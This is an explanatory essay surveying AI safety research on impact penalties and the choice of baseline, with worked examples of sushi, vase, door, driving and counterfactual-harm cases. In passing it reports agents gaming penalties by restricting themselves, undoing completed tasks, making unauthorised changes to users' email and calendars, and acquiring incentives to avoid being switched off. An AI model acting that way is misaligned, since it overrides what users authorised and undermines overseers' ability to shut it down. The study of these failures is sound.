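Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and deviation measure in a study they released in 2018 and revised in 2019. Their agent was a tabular learner, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects them by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 runs in each world, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. For each penalty, the team tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the undesired behaviour, such as putting the vase back.

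A third world, the box world, has a box between the agent and its goal, and no belt. Reaching the goal is again worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point for every move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still push it back.

The table gives the scores for the two reachability measures with a discount of 0.99. Relative reachability here counts only losses. "High" means a score at or near that of the best behaviour.

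| World and deviation measure | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | 0.8 | Similar to no penalty | High | High |
| Sushi, relative reachability | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase, unreachability | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Vase, relative reachability | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box, unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box, relative reachability | 0 | High | High | High |

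In the box world, the deviation measure causes the failure. Even if the agent pushes the box to the right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum for either route, and the agent takes the shorter one whatever the baseline. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state with the box somewhere else.

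The unreachability penalty doesn't make the agent interfere in the sushi world, for a similar reason. The belt has moved on, so the agent can't get back to the starting state whether it saves the sushi or not. The penalty is therefore the same in both cases and doesn't affect what the agent does. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact of the simulated world, so it is hardly a point in favour of the measure.

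Under the initial inaction baseline the vase ends up broken, and an agent that has rescued it needs a few steps to reach that state. With a discount of 0.99, three steps would give an unreachability of about 0.03, a tiny penalty that the agent incurs at every step until it breaks the vase. With no discount, the loss-only version of relative reachability gives no penalty, because the agent could still break the vase at any time, so the agent leaves it alone. If gains count too, the penalty returns, because an intact vase leaves open possibilities that a broken one doesn't. Under this baseline, every agent whose penalty counted gains put the vase back.

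The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because the team chose each weight by checking how well the agent behaved by the designer's standards, information the agent never received. A score of 0 means that none of the eight weights produced good behaviour, while a high score shows only that at least one did. Someone using the penalty in a new setting would still have to find a good weight.

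The plain agent also did well in two of the three worlds, where it hardly ever put the vase back and mostly left the sushi alone. Those worlds therefore test whether a penalty creates a new problem. Only the box world tests whether the penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do.

A simulator gave the agent the exact outcome of each no-op. The results are therefore clear evidence about the choice of baseline, but real settings offer no such simulator, as Dahl found in his study of senators. Even with the simulator, the full version of relative reachability was practical only in very small environments, because it compares every pair of states.

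### Never switched on, or present and idle?

The inaction baselines in these experiments leave the agent in place, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline in which the AI was never turned on. To define this baseline precisely, they imagine sending the AI's start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has a low impact if any given future is about equally likely whether or not the signal gets through.

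The two futures will always differ in the position of some atoms, so they describe the world by millions or billions of broader facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where V is a complete set of values for those facts. This is the size of Dahl's M, with switching on the AI as the act and the state of the world as the response. Dahl's president could choose his moments, but chance alone decides whether the signal gets through, so a difference between the two probabilities must be due to the AI.

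Using probabilities also keeps the AI from being penalized for effects that nobody could predict. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice rather than Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice narrowly wins. The breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have predicted how, so it hardly affected either candidate's probability of winning. A penalty that compares particular states works less well in chaotic environments. Lindner and colleagues warn that nearly every action there will lead to a state far from the baseline, under either inaction baseline. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent does nothing, and if it has a low weight, the agent may do real damage.

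Armstrong and Levinstein suggest another penalty, based on whether the AI leaves traces. They reason that a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London probably had very little impact if no record of them survives. The penalty would depend on how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell whether the AI had ever been on.

An AI can change the world just by being there, for instance if people behave differently when they know it is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sealing it off so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on, which would leave only the effects of its decisions. Later researchers mostly used an idle agent as the baseline instead. Lindner and colleagues note that this is slightly different because an agent's presence can influence its environment.

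An absence baseline is the world where the AI was never turned on. It suits an owner deciding whether to install the agent at all. An omission baseline, the world where the agent is on but idle, suits an agent choosing its next action.

### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts an agent as harmful if things go worse than they would have if nobody had deployed it. In a grid example, the world without the agent is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze everything in its starting state would therefore destroy almost half of the value, but a penalty based on the starting state would treat this as ideal behaviour.

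Some researchers still use the stepwise inaction baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. In their simulated worlds, based on a Chinese story about a boy who breaks a vat to save a child, an agent has to reach a goal and can smash vats on the way. In a world with only an empty vat, the vat survived about 4% of the time without the penalty and more than 99% of the time with it.

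When someone was trapped in the vat, however, the agent with the penalty freed them in only 0.3% of runs, because smashing the vat changes the world and leaving someone inside does not. The agent without the penalty freed the person in almost 99% of runs, but only because the vat was in its way. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for the other person's welfare to get a deliberate rescue. Similarly, the doctor who withholds a treatment causes no harm if the default is no treatment.

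Some work on supervising more capable systems also compares an action with doing nothing. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalise an agent's action according to how differently a group of overseers score it from a cautious alternative, such as deferring to someone or doing nothing.

Inaction is an awkward baseline for an office assistant, because a requested email departs from doing nothing just as much as an unwanted one. Some researchers therefore use a different baseline. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference policy, while the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a list of the changes the user has authorised. If someone asks an assistant to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it also cancels the rest, the extra cancellations count as damage under this benchmark,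 even though the assistant has completed the task. The benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across eleven language models, 15% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 13% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

In 45 of the tasks the request is ambiguous, for example because there are two emails the user might want forwarded. The list of authorised changes is then empty, and the assistant should ask before it changes anything. The standard is again to leave everything as it is, but the models changed something in 39% of these runs.

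## Which delayed effects and reversals does each inaction baseline get wrong?

Only the stepwise inaction baseline gave good results in the calculations for both conveyor belts. Its weakness is damage that takes time to appear. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so the vase is also broken in the baseline and the agent is not penalized.

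Inaction rollouts fix this problem. At each step the program makes two forecasts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and assumes in both that the agent does nothing more. The penalty depends on how the two forecasts differ. Suppose the vase takes two steps to fall after the agent lets go, and breaking it loses the agent 10 points, as in the conveyor belt example.

| Step | Event | Forecast from the actual state | Forecast from the stepwise baseline | Penalty |
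|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent drops the vase | Broken | Intact | 10 |
| 2 | The vase is falling | Broken | Broken | 0 |
| 3 | The vase hits the ground | Broken | Broken | 0 |

The agent now pays for the breakage once, when it lets go.

### The open door and the red light

Rollouts work less well when the agent could still prevent the damage. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives two examples of this. (Vika is the name under which Krakovna posts online.)

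In one example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues analyse, the wind then knocks over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. Suppose the agent opens the door at step 1, the vase breaks at step 2 if the door is still open, and the agent reaches the shop at step 4. It earns 50 points for getting there and loses 1 point if it closes the door, because that takes an extra step. It also loses 10 points whenever the comparison shows a broken vase that would otherwise be intact. These figures are invented, and the only effects they cover are those of the vase and the delay.

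| Baseline | Total if the agent leaves the door open | Total if it closes the door | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 50 | 50 − 1 = 49 | Leave it open |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 − 1 = 39 | Leave it open |
| Initial inaction | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 − 1 = 49 | Close it |

With rollouts, the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast shows the vase breaking if it does nothing more. It doesn't get them back by closing the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and let the vase break, so the agent loses no more points for walking away. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent loses another 10 points for closing the door, because that saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

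Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent would still be at home with the door shut and the vase intact. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase at steps 2, 3 and 4 unless it closes the door. If the wind rose only after the agent had reached the shop and the run had ended, detecting the damage under this baseline would require a rollout at the end.

In Krakovna's other example, an agent drives along a straight road and earns a reward for reaching the far end. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at the same speed if the agent does nothing. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the forecast collision when it accelerates. That penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes, so it has no reason to brake and would probably lose more points if it did. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason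 to stop because it compares the collision with what would have happened if the car had never set off.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong argued from this example that a penalty must partly reflect what matters to people, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and the deviation measure should distinguish them by giving the effect on the pedestrian more weight.

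### Cleaning up or undoing the task

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on its conveyor belt are both forms of offsetting, but people want only the first.

Krakovna explains that the rescue is the point of the task, while opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. Lindner and colleagues generalise this, saying that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something the agent did on the way to completing its task, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing it.

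The initial inaction baseline rewards the agent both for undoing the task and for cleaning up, while the stepwise baseline rewards it for neither. A designer who removes the first incentive therefore also removes the second. The starting-state baseline handles both the door and the vase correctly, but it leads to interference, such as taking the sushi from the hungry person.

### Paying for as long as the task stays done

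Krakovna prefers to keep the initial inaction baseline and change the task reward. On the conveyor belt, an agent that earned 5 points for every step with an intact vase did better by leaving the vase off the belt. Krakovna thinks it is reasonable to expect a designer to specify which results of the task should last, so that the reward protects those results and the penalty covers everything else.

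One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real damage. Suppose a robot pumps water out of a flooded cellar, and the penalty for the dry cellar is 4 points per step. The designer has to set the reward above 4 points per step, or the robot will let the water back in. If pumping also floods the garden next door, at a further penalty of 3 points per step, a robot that gets 5 points per step will stop, but one that gets 10, which a designer might choose to be on the safe side, will keep flooding the garden.

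They also object that many tasks have no end state. For example, a robot that delivers parcels all day gets a reward for each one, and no single state of the world shows that it has finished.

Their remaining objection is that a reward at every step gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent that receives 5 points per step loses 5 for every step it misses, whereas one that has already received a single reward of 50 points for rescuing the vase loses nothing. The designer could try to make the reward continue after shutdown for as long as the vase is intact. But if the vase is safer with the agent guarding it, the agent would still do better by staying on.

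### Moving the starting point of the comparison

If the designer can't change the reward in this way, Vika suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. The agent's actions are then compared with doing nothing since its last reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, so the agent loses points for putting it back. The agent on its way to the shop has not yet received a reward, so its baseline is still the house with the door shut.

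This gives the right result in both examples, but only if rewards are rare and given only when a task is actually complete. Designers often add small rewards for partial progress. If the agent earned a point for getting out of the house, the comparison would restart with the door open and the vase about to fall. Krakovna therefore assumes no such rewards, and adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end.

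Even then, restarting the baseline fails when the agent can clean up only after finishing the task. Suppose a robot puts a ladder in the hallway to change a light bulb and receives its reward when the bulb lights up. The new baseline has the ladder in the hallway, so the robot gains nothing by putting it away. A rollout at the restart would penalize the robot for the ladder, but the penalty would be the same whether or not the robot then removed it, just as with the door.

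Naiff and Goel's future inaction baseline is the world as it would become if the agent did nothing from now on. At each step, they compare taking one action and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all. This is the stepwise comparison with a rollout, so it also gives the agent no reason to close the door. The designer has to choose how far ahead to look, and will miss any damage that appears after that.

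Naiff and Goel also consider a compromise, in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps and compares the plan with doing nothing for the same period. If the period is long enough to include both opening and closing the door, the agent does better by closing it. It has no reason to reverse anything it did before the period began. They think this may be a reasonable balance, because reversing an old change can do serious harm if people have made decisions that depend on the change, such as building a school beside a new bridge.

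But how long an effect has lasted is a poor guide to whether people want it reversed. In the conveyor belt example, the agent can rescue the vase and put it back on the belt within two steps, even though people want the vase kept safe. Scaffolding should come down even if it has been up for a year.

### Rewarding the ability to do other tasks

Krakovna and colleagues point out that side effects can matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. Their future-task method therefore adds a reward for how well the agent could carry out a possible future task, and treats every state of the world as an equally likely goal. As in the reachability measures, a goal n steps away contributes γⁿ.

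On its own, this reward encourages interference. A person who eats the sushi makes every future task involving sushi impossible, so the agent does better by taking the dish away. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent, which has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents could have completed it. If the reference agent needs m steps, the contribution becomes

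γ^max(n, m).

With a discount of 0.99, an agent that needs three steps while the reference agent needs five gets a reward of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, with nothing extra for being faster. If the real agent has broken the vase, it gets no reward for tasks that require the vase. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can't complete the sushi tasks, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. In deterministic environments, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

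The team tested it in simulated worlds, including the sushi belt, the box world and a room with a vase on the shortest route. They added puzzles in which the agent collects two or three coins and may push the same number of boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number per run of interferences in the sushi world and of side effects in the others. "Reversibility" is a reward for still being able to return to the starting state.

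| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks without baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

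The exact version ran out of memory in the largest puzzle, so the team also used a small neural network to estimate the future-task reward. This approximation prevented most side effects. Adding the baseline changed the results only in the sushi puzzle, where something happens that the agent did not cause.

These results are better evidence than the 2018 study's in one respect. The team chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task, or nearly so for the approximate version, rather than the weight that produced the best behaviour. A designer could do the same without knowing in advance which side effects to look for.

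However, none of these worlds tests offsetting. The argument about the door is a worked example, not an experiment, and the vase in this study stands on the floor. Because the method compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, it would reward the agent for closing the door and for putting a rescued vase back on its belt. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to stop the agent from putting the vase back, so the objections of Lindner and colleagues apply again.

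### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong replied to Vika that the stepwise penalty is also inconsistent over time, meaning that an agent may pay to limit its own later choices. His argument uses the attainable utility measure. For each other goal the agent might pursue, the penalty is

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|,

where Q is the best score the agent could go on to achieve after taking action a, or after doing nothing, in state s.

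Suppose an agent earns 50 points for pressing a blue button two steps away. The penalty uses one other goal, pressing a red button, which the agent has no reason to do. The red button is worth 80 points in the penalty's calculation, halved for each step the agent is from it. The agent starts three steps away, so its attainable score is 10. Each step towards the blue button also brings the agent one step closer to the red one, which raises the score to 20 and then to 40.

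| Plan | Penalty for restricting itself | Penalty for step 1 | Penalty for step 2 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the blue button | None | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Make itself unable to press red, then walk | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

The agent would give up as much as 20 points to be able to restrict itself, even though it was never going to press the red button. The restriction only changes what the agent is assumed to have been able to do when the penalty is calculated.

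*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), a follow-up, argues that the problem is caused by the deviation measure, which depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, rather than by the stepwise baseline restarting the comparison at every step. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem. In the example, the agent would lose 10 points after the first step and 30 after the second if it just walked, a total of 40. If it first spent a step restricting itself, it would lose 10 points at each of three steps, a total of 30. Under either baseline, a penalty that only counted broken vases would give it no reason to restrict itself.

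According to the follow-up, we can describe an agent that has disabled its arm as having fewer actions, or as being in a state where some actions have no effect. The agent is technically consistent under the second description, although it behaves the same way under both. One reader suggested that a separate system could calculate the penalty as if the agent still had all its original abilities, so that disabling the arm would not reduce the penalty.

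Changing the rollouts can create a similar inconsistency. Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout treats every action as the agent's last, so an agent that jumps can't plan its landing. They suggest forecasting what the agent would actually do next. An agent that plans to close the door would then get no penalty for opening it. But once outside, it could save a step by walking away, and under the stepwise baseline it still wouldn't be penalized for the broken vase. If the forecast correctly predicts this, the agent gets a 10-point penalty when it opens the door. It would then do better if it could commit in advance to closing the door.

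### When any action changes everything

Rollouts also have to be long enough to include delayed damage, but in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow quickly, longer rollouts make harmless actions look worse. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger could affect the weather, which could delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born.

Lindner and colleagues point out that this matters most when the unpredictable effects come from ordinary actions such as moving, which a robot can't avoid the way it can avoid firing a weapon. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics simulator will predict large consequences from every step it takes. Describing the world more coarsely, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, only partly helps, because a change in the weather shows up even in a coarse description.

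Comparing probabilities rather than particular histories avoids much of this. But Krakovna and colleagues give an example where we seem to need the particular history. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. We want the agent not to interfere on those occasions and not to break the vase on the others. An agent that always protected the vase from the person, and then broke it itself one time in ten, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. To detect this, we would have to know what the person was going to do on each occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

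### Later attempts to separate the two kinds of offsetting

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, treat side effects as a problem for an agent that begins with a rough objective and learns the true one later. The agent should balance progress now against its ability to pursue whatever objective it may receive. They tested agents that learned the true objective after ten steps. In the box world, an agent with an attainable utility penalty outscored an agent without one on 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In a world where a person paces back and forth, the figure was only 49%.

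Turner and colleagues' theory doesn't settle which baseline to use. A baseline appears in one version of their formula, but only in a term that the agent can't affect, so every choice of baseline leads to the same behaviour. An agent that followed the formula exactly could therefore have a reason to save the sushi, like the future-task agent without a baseline. They say that choosing a baseline for existing penalties "remains more of an art than a science".

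*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proposes a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel present it, the penalty at each step is the change in the agent's distance from the baseline, so the agent regains points when it reduces that distance. This fixes the door example, where closing the door regained no points. But with the initial inaction baseline, the agent would also regain points for putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

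More recent work by Marklund and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, and Overman and Bayati also offers no baseline that rewards closing the door but not putting the vase back. In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues still described the usual baseline in this field as an agent that takes no action.

An untested 2021 suggestion by Lindner and colleagues comes closest. A designer would draw a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and mark the goal on it. The agent could then reverse any of its effects except those that the goal causes. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to stay intact, so the agent must leave it off the belt. Arriving at the shop doesn't cause the front door to be open, so the agent may close it. The robot may also put its ladder away, because the lit bulb doesn't cause the ladder to be in the hallway.

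Lindner and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to tasks without a clear goal state. The rule would also stop an agent from undoing harm caused by reaching its goal. If a robot's task is to warm a cold house and the heat dries out the plants, the rule would stop the robot from watering them, because the dry soil is a consequence of reaching the goal.

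## Should an AI be compared with doing nothing or with acting acceptably?

At the end of their 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues described a problem with the stepwise inaction baseline they had recommended. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering. Suppose an AI agent driving the car takes a bend so sharply that a passenger's coffee spills. If it had done nothing instead, the car would have left the road and the coffee would have spilled anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for the spill.

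Suppose the damage is 0 if the agent takes the bend smoothly, 1 if it spills the coffee and 100 if the car crashes (invented figures). The table shows the penalty when it depends on the difference between the damage from the agent's action and the damage in the baseline.

| What the agent does | No-op baseline, counting losses only | No-op baseline, counting losses and gains | Baseline of following the road smoothly |
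|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the bend smoothly | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Takes it sharply and spills the coffee | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose an AI is driving a car that would crash if the AI did nothing. If its impact penalty counts only losses relative to doing nothing, it isn't penalized for scraping a parked car or spilling coffee, because the crash would have been worse. If the penalty also counts gains, careful driving is penalized most, because its outcome is furthest from the crash.

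Lindner and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot does no harm by standing still, but that many machines need continuous control. The initial inaction baseline often helps, because a car that the agent never started would still be parked. But if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, the car is already moving in the starting state. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

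### Shimi's question

In the comments on Vika's 2020 post about baselines, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact penalty should depend on how good the baseline is. The baseline is sometimes an outcome that should not happen, such as the death of a pedestrian. Shimi thought an agent should depart from a bad baseline, and that the penalty should apply only when it departs from a good one.

Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. Designers use it to filter out effects the agent did not cause, since an agent penalized for those effects has a reason to interfere. To specify what should happen, designers would usually need human input about each environment, and they are trying to avoid relying on that input. She likened doing nothing to never being deployed, saying that if someone dies while an AI sits unused, the death is not part of the AI's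 impact.

That comparison fits the initial inaction baseline better than the stepwise one. In the red-light example, an agent that has already accelerated and then does nothing is in a different position from an agent that was never deployed.

Alexander Turner, who had helped devise the stepwise baseline, asked Shimi, "how do you know what should happen?" Shimi suggested comparing each option with the current state, since killing someone is a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being switched off. In the current state the agent is running and can pursue its goals, so a shutdown would count as a large change.

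### How far the parallel with coercion goes

Philosophers have had much the same argument about threats. The slave who refuses the task is no worse off than on any other day, just as the passenger with spilled coffee is no worse off than in a crash. In both cases the baseline is so bad that a lesser wrong doesn't count as making the person worse off. An obvious remedy is to compare with what ought to happen, but Turner's question then resembles the complaint that Wertheimer's test is circular.

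But the slave really would have been beaten each day, whereas nobody expects a driver to let go of the wheel, as the no-op baseline assumes. A designer can therefore make the baseline more realistic without making any moral judgement, by asking what an ordinary driver would do.

The circularity is also a bigger problem for a designer than for a court, which can look up a pharmacist's duties when a case comes before it. If a designer could specify what the agent should do in every situation, she could reward it for doing that and wouldn't need an impact penalty.

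A baseline of acceptable conduct is therefore useful only if it is much easier to specify than good conduct as a whole. "Follow the road smoothly" may qualify. The coffee stays in the cup when the car does this, so comparing against the baseline exposes the spill even though the rule contains nothing about coffee. Krakovna and colleagues observe that it is difficult to define such a baseline in a way that doesn't depend on the task. For example, a rule about roads doesn't help with an agent that controls a furnace.

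If the coffee ends up on the floor in both histories, the deviation measure won't show the spill, even if it gives serious effects more weight, as Krakovna suggested for the pedestrian.

### Who supplies the norm?

One substitute for the no-op is a policy that an expert designs and knows to be safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest this, but warn that designing one can take a long time and is not always feasible. The agent is also judged against the engineer's standard, so if her policy is harmful, the agent can do as much harm without penalty. Suppose her policy is to brake to a halt in the current lane whenever something goes wrong. This may be safe on a quiet street but cause a pile-up on a motorway, and the agent would then not be penalised for any smaller collision. Other engineers can at least read, test and correct her policy.

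In the 2020 discussion, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each step. The norm then comes from the reward or examples used to train that policy. If the designer forgot about coffee when she wrote the reward, the simple policy may spill it on every bend, and the more capable agent can then do the same without a penalty, even though the penalty was meant to cover such omissions. Training the simple policy on human driving might work better, because people avoid many kinds of damage they would never think to list.

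A third possibility is to compare what the agent does with what people expected it to do. This fits how we judge other drivers. We don't usually think that everyone who passes us has saved our life by staying awake, although that would follow if the baseline were a driver who does nothing. But we do notice the impact if one of them falls asleep and blocks the road.

This norm depends on what the people affected expect, but they can get used to bad conduct. After a month with a clumsy agent, passengers expect spilled coffee, so another spill has no impact if "expected" means "predicted". The manufacturer could reduce the penalty by posting a notice that warns of a rough ride. Passengers may also disagree about what to expect, or have no definite expectation in an unfamiliar situation. Their expectations are probably a better guide to what will seem like a large impact than to what a program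 should calculate.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 post "The Hippocratic principle" proposed a delegation baseline. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent can hand each decision to a human, and the baseline is how well things would be expected to go if it always did so. This makes the human's own conduct the norm. A user has reason to accept this standard, since an agent that meets it is expected to do at least as well as she would have done alone. But if she is a poor driver, the standard allows the agent to drive just as poorly.

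Delegation can also come too late. Bob's self-driving car would have crashed before the end of the time allowed for him to take control, so handing him the decision and waiting might have had the same result as doing nothing. A baseline in which Bob had been driving since the start of the journey would avoid this problem, but it would require guessing whether he would have met the stationary car at all.

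### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues leave the norm for the user of their definition to fill in. They compare what the agent did with a default action. Let y be the actual outcome of action a, let y′ be an outcome that the default might have led to, and let U measure how well off the person is. The counterfactual harm is

h(a, y) = sum over y′ of P(y′ under the default | a, y) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y)).

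The probability takes account of what actually happened, so it concerns this person rather than the average person. Because of the maximum, possible histories in which the person would have been worse off don't cancel out those in which they would have been better off.

Consider again the disease that kills half of untreated patients. Suppose clinical guidelines recommend the treatment that cures 80% of patients and kills 20%. A doctor follows them, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and assume that the reaction is not evidence about whether the patient would have survived without the drug.

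| Default action | Chance that this patient would have lived | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0.5 |
| The recommended treatment | 0% | 0 |
| The other treatment, which kills nobody | 80% | 0.8 |

If the default is the recommended treatment, the doctor gave exactly that treatment, so the harm is zero whatever happens to the patient. Beckers and colleagues consider this a flaw, because they think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident, and that the recommended treatment is the most obvious default. Richens and colleagues answer that to judge whether the drug itself did harm, we should compare it with no treatment, whatever the doctor was expected to do.

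This answer is reasonable, but it makes the choice of question very important. For example, if a hospital can choose the default after a patient dies, it can decide whether it counts as having caused harm.

Richens and colleagues also use the measure to guide decisions. The agent maximises U − λh, where λ is how strongly it avoids harm. In one example, Alice has invested $80, and her return averages $100 but varies widely. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

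An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that also penalises variation in the return never chooses the clever trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. The penalty counts the market's fluctuations as the assistant's doing, much as a starting-state baseline counts the eaten sushi as the agent's doing. An assistant that avoids counterfactual harm never reduces Alice's expected return.

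Here the default filters out effects the agent didn't cause, as Krakovna wanted a baseline to do. But it also makes whatever Alice was already doing the standard of comparison. If her investment was reckless, an assistant that leaves it alone causes no harm by this measure.

Richens and colleagues modelled treatment with the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using no drug as the default for measuring harm. They found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. But with that default, even a negligently small dose might look harmless.

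### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, which need not be the result of any particular action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome leaves the person below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In the medical case, if the default is that the patient lives, the drug harmed him even though the guidelines recommended it. If the default is that he dies, the first condition fails and the drug did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues likewise treat disputes about euthanasia as disagreements about the right default for a patient in great pain.

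They also consider a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default could include a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, he just fails to benefit the waiter.

For the winding road, a designer could set the default as arriving unhurt with the coffee still in the cup, without specifying how to steer. The second condition is meant to stop her from blaming the agent for every disappointment, but Richens and colleagues think it is too easy to satisfy. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so he would have died either way. But the definition lets an analyst hold fixed that the other sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded,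 so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

Beckers and colleagues partly deal with worse alternatives by counting harm as *strict* only if the alternative would not in fact have led to an even worse outcome. They apply this condition to Bob's injury. If the car could only do nothing or steer into the fence, it harmed him but not strictly, because doing nothing would have injured him more. If it could also have alerted him, and he is right about his driving, it harmed him strictly. The manufacturer's excuse therefore depends on not counting the alert as an option.

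### When does a worse alternative excuse a harm?

The problem of the winding road also arises between people. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals $1 from a man who has $2, which prevents a second thief from taking both dollars. If the first thief had done nothing, the man would have lost both dollars, so by a simple comparison with that outcome, she benefited him by $1.

To avoid this result, they hold fixed that the second thief took nothing. Without the first theft, the man would then have kept his $2, so the first thief harmed him by $1. The same method could show that the sharp turn spilled the coffee. If we hold fixed that the car stays on the road and change only the turn, the coffee stays in the cup.

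But Richens and colleagues also describe someone who kills a captive with a painless shot because she has no other way to stop a torturer from killing him slowly. The causal structure is exactly the same as in the theft. The shot harms the captive if we assume the torturer would have done nothing without it, but spares him something worse if we assume the torturer would have acted. They favour the second comparison here because she shot him to prevent the torture.

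So we can't tell from the causal structure alone when a worse alternative excuses a harm. Someone programming the car would have to decide in advance whether the spill is more like the theft, which the agent could have left out, or the shot, which was the only way to prevent something worse. If a slower turn was possible, the spill is more like the theft.

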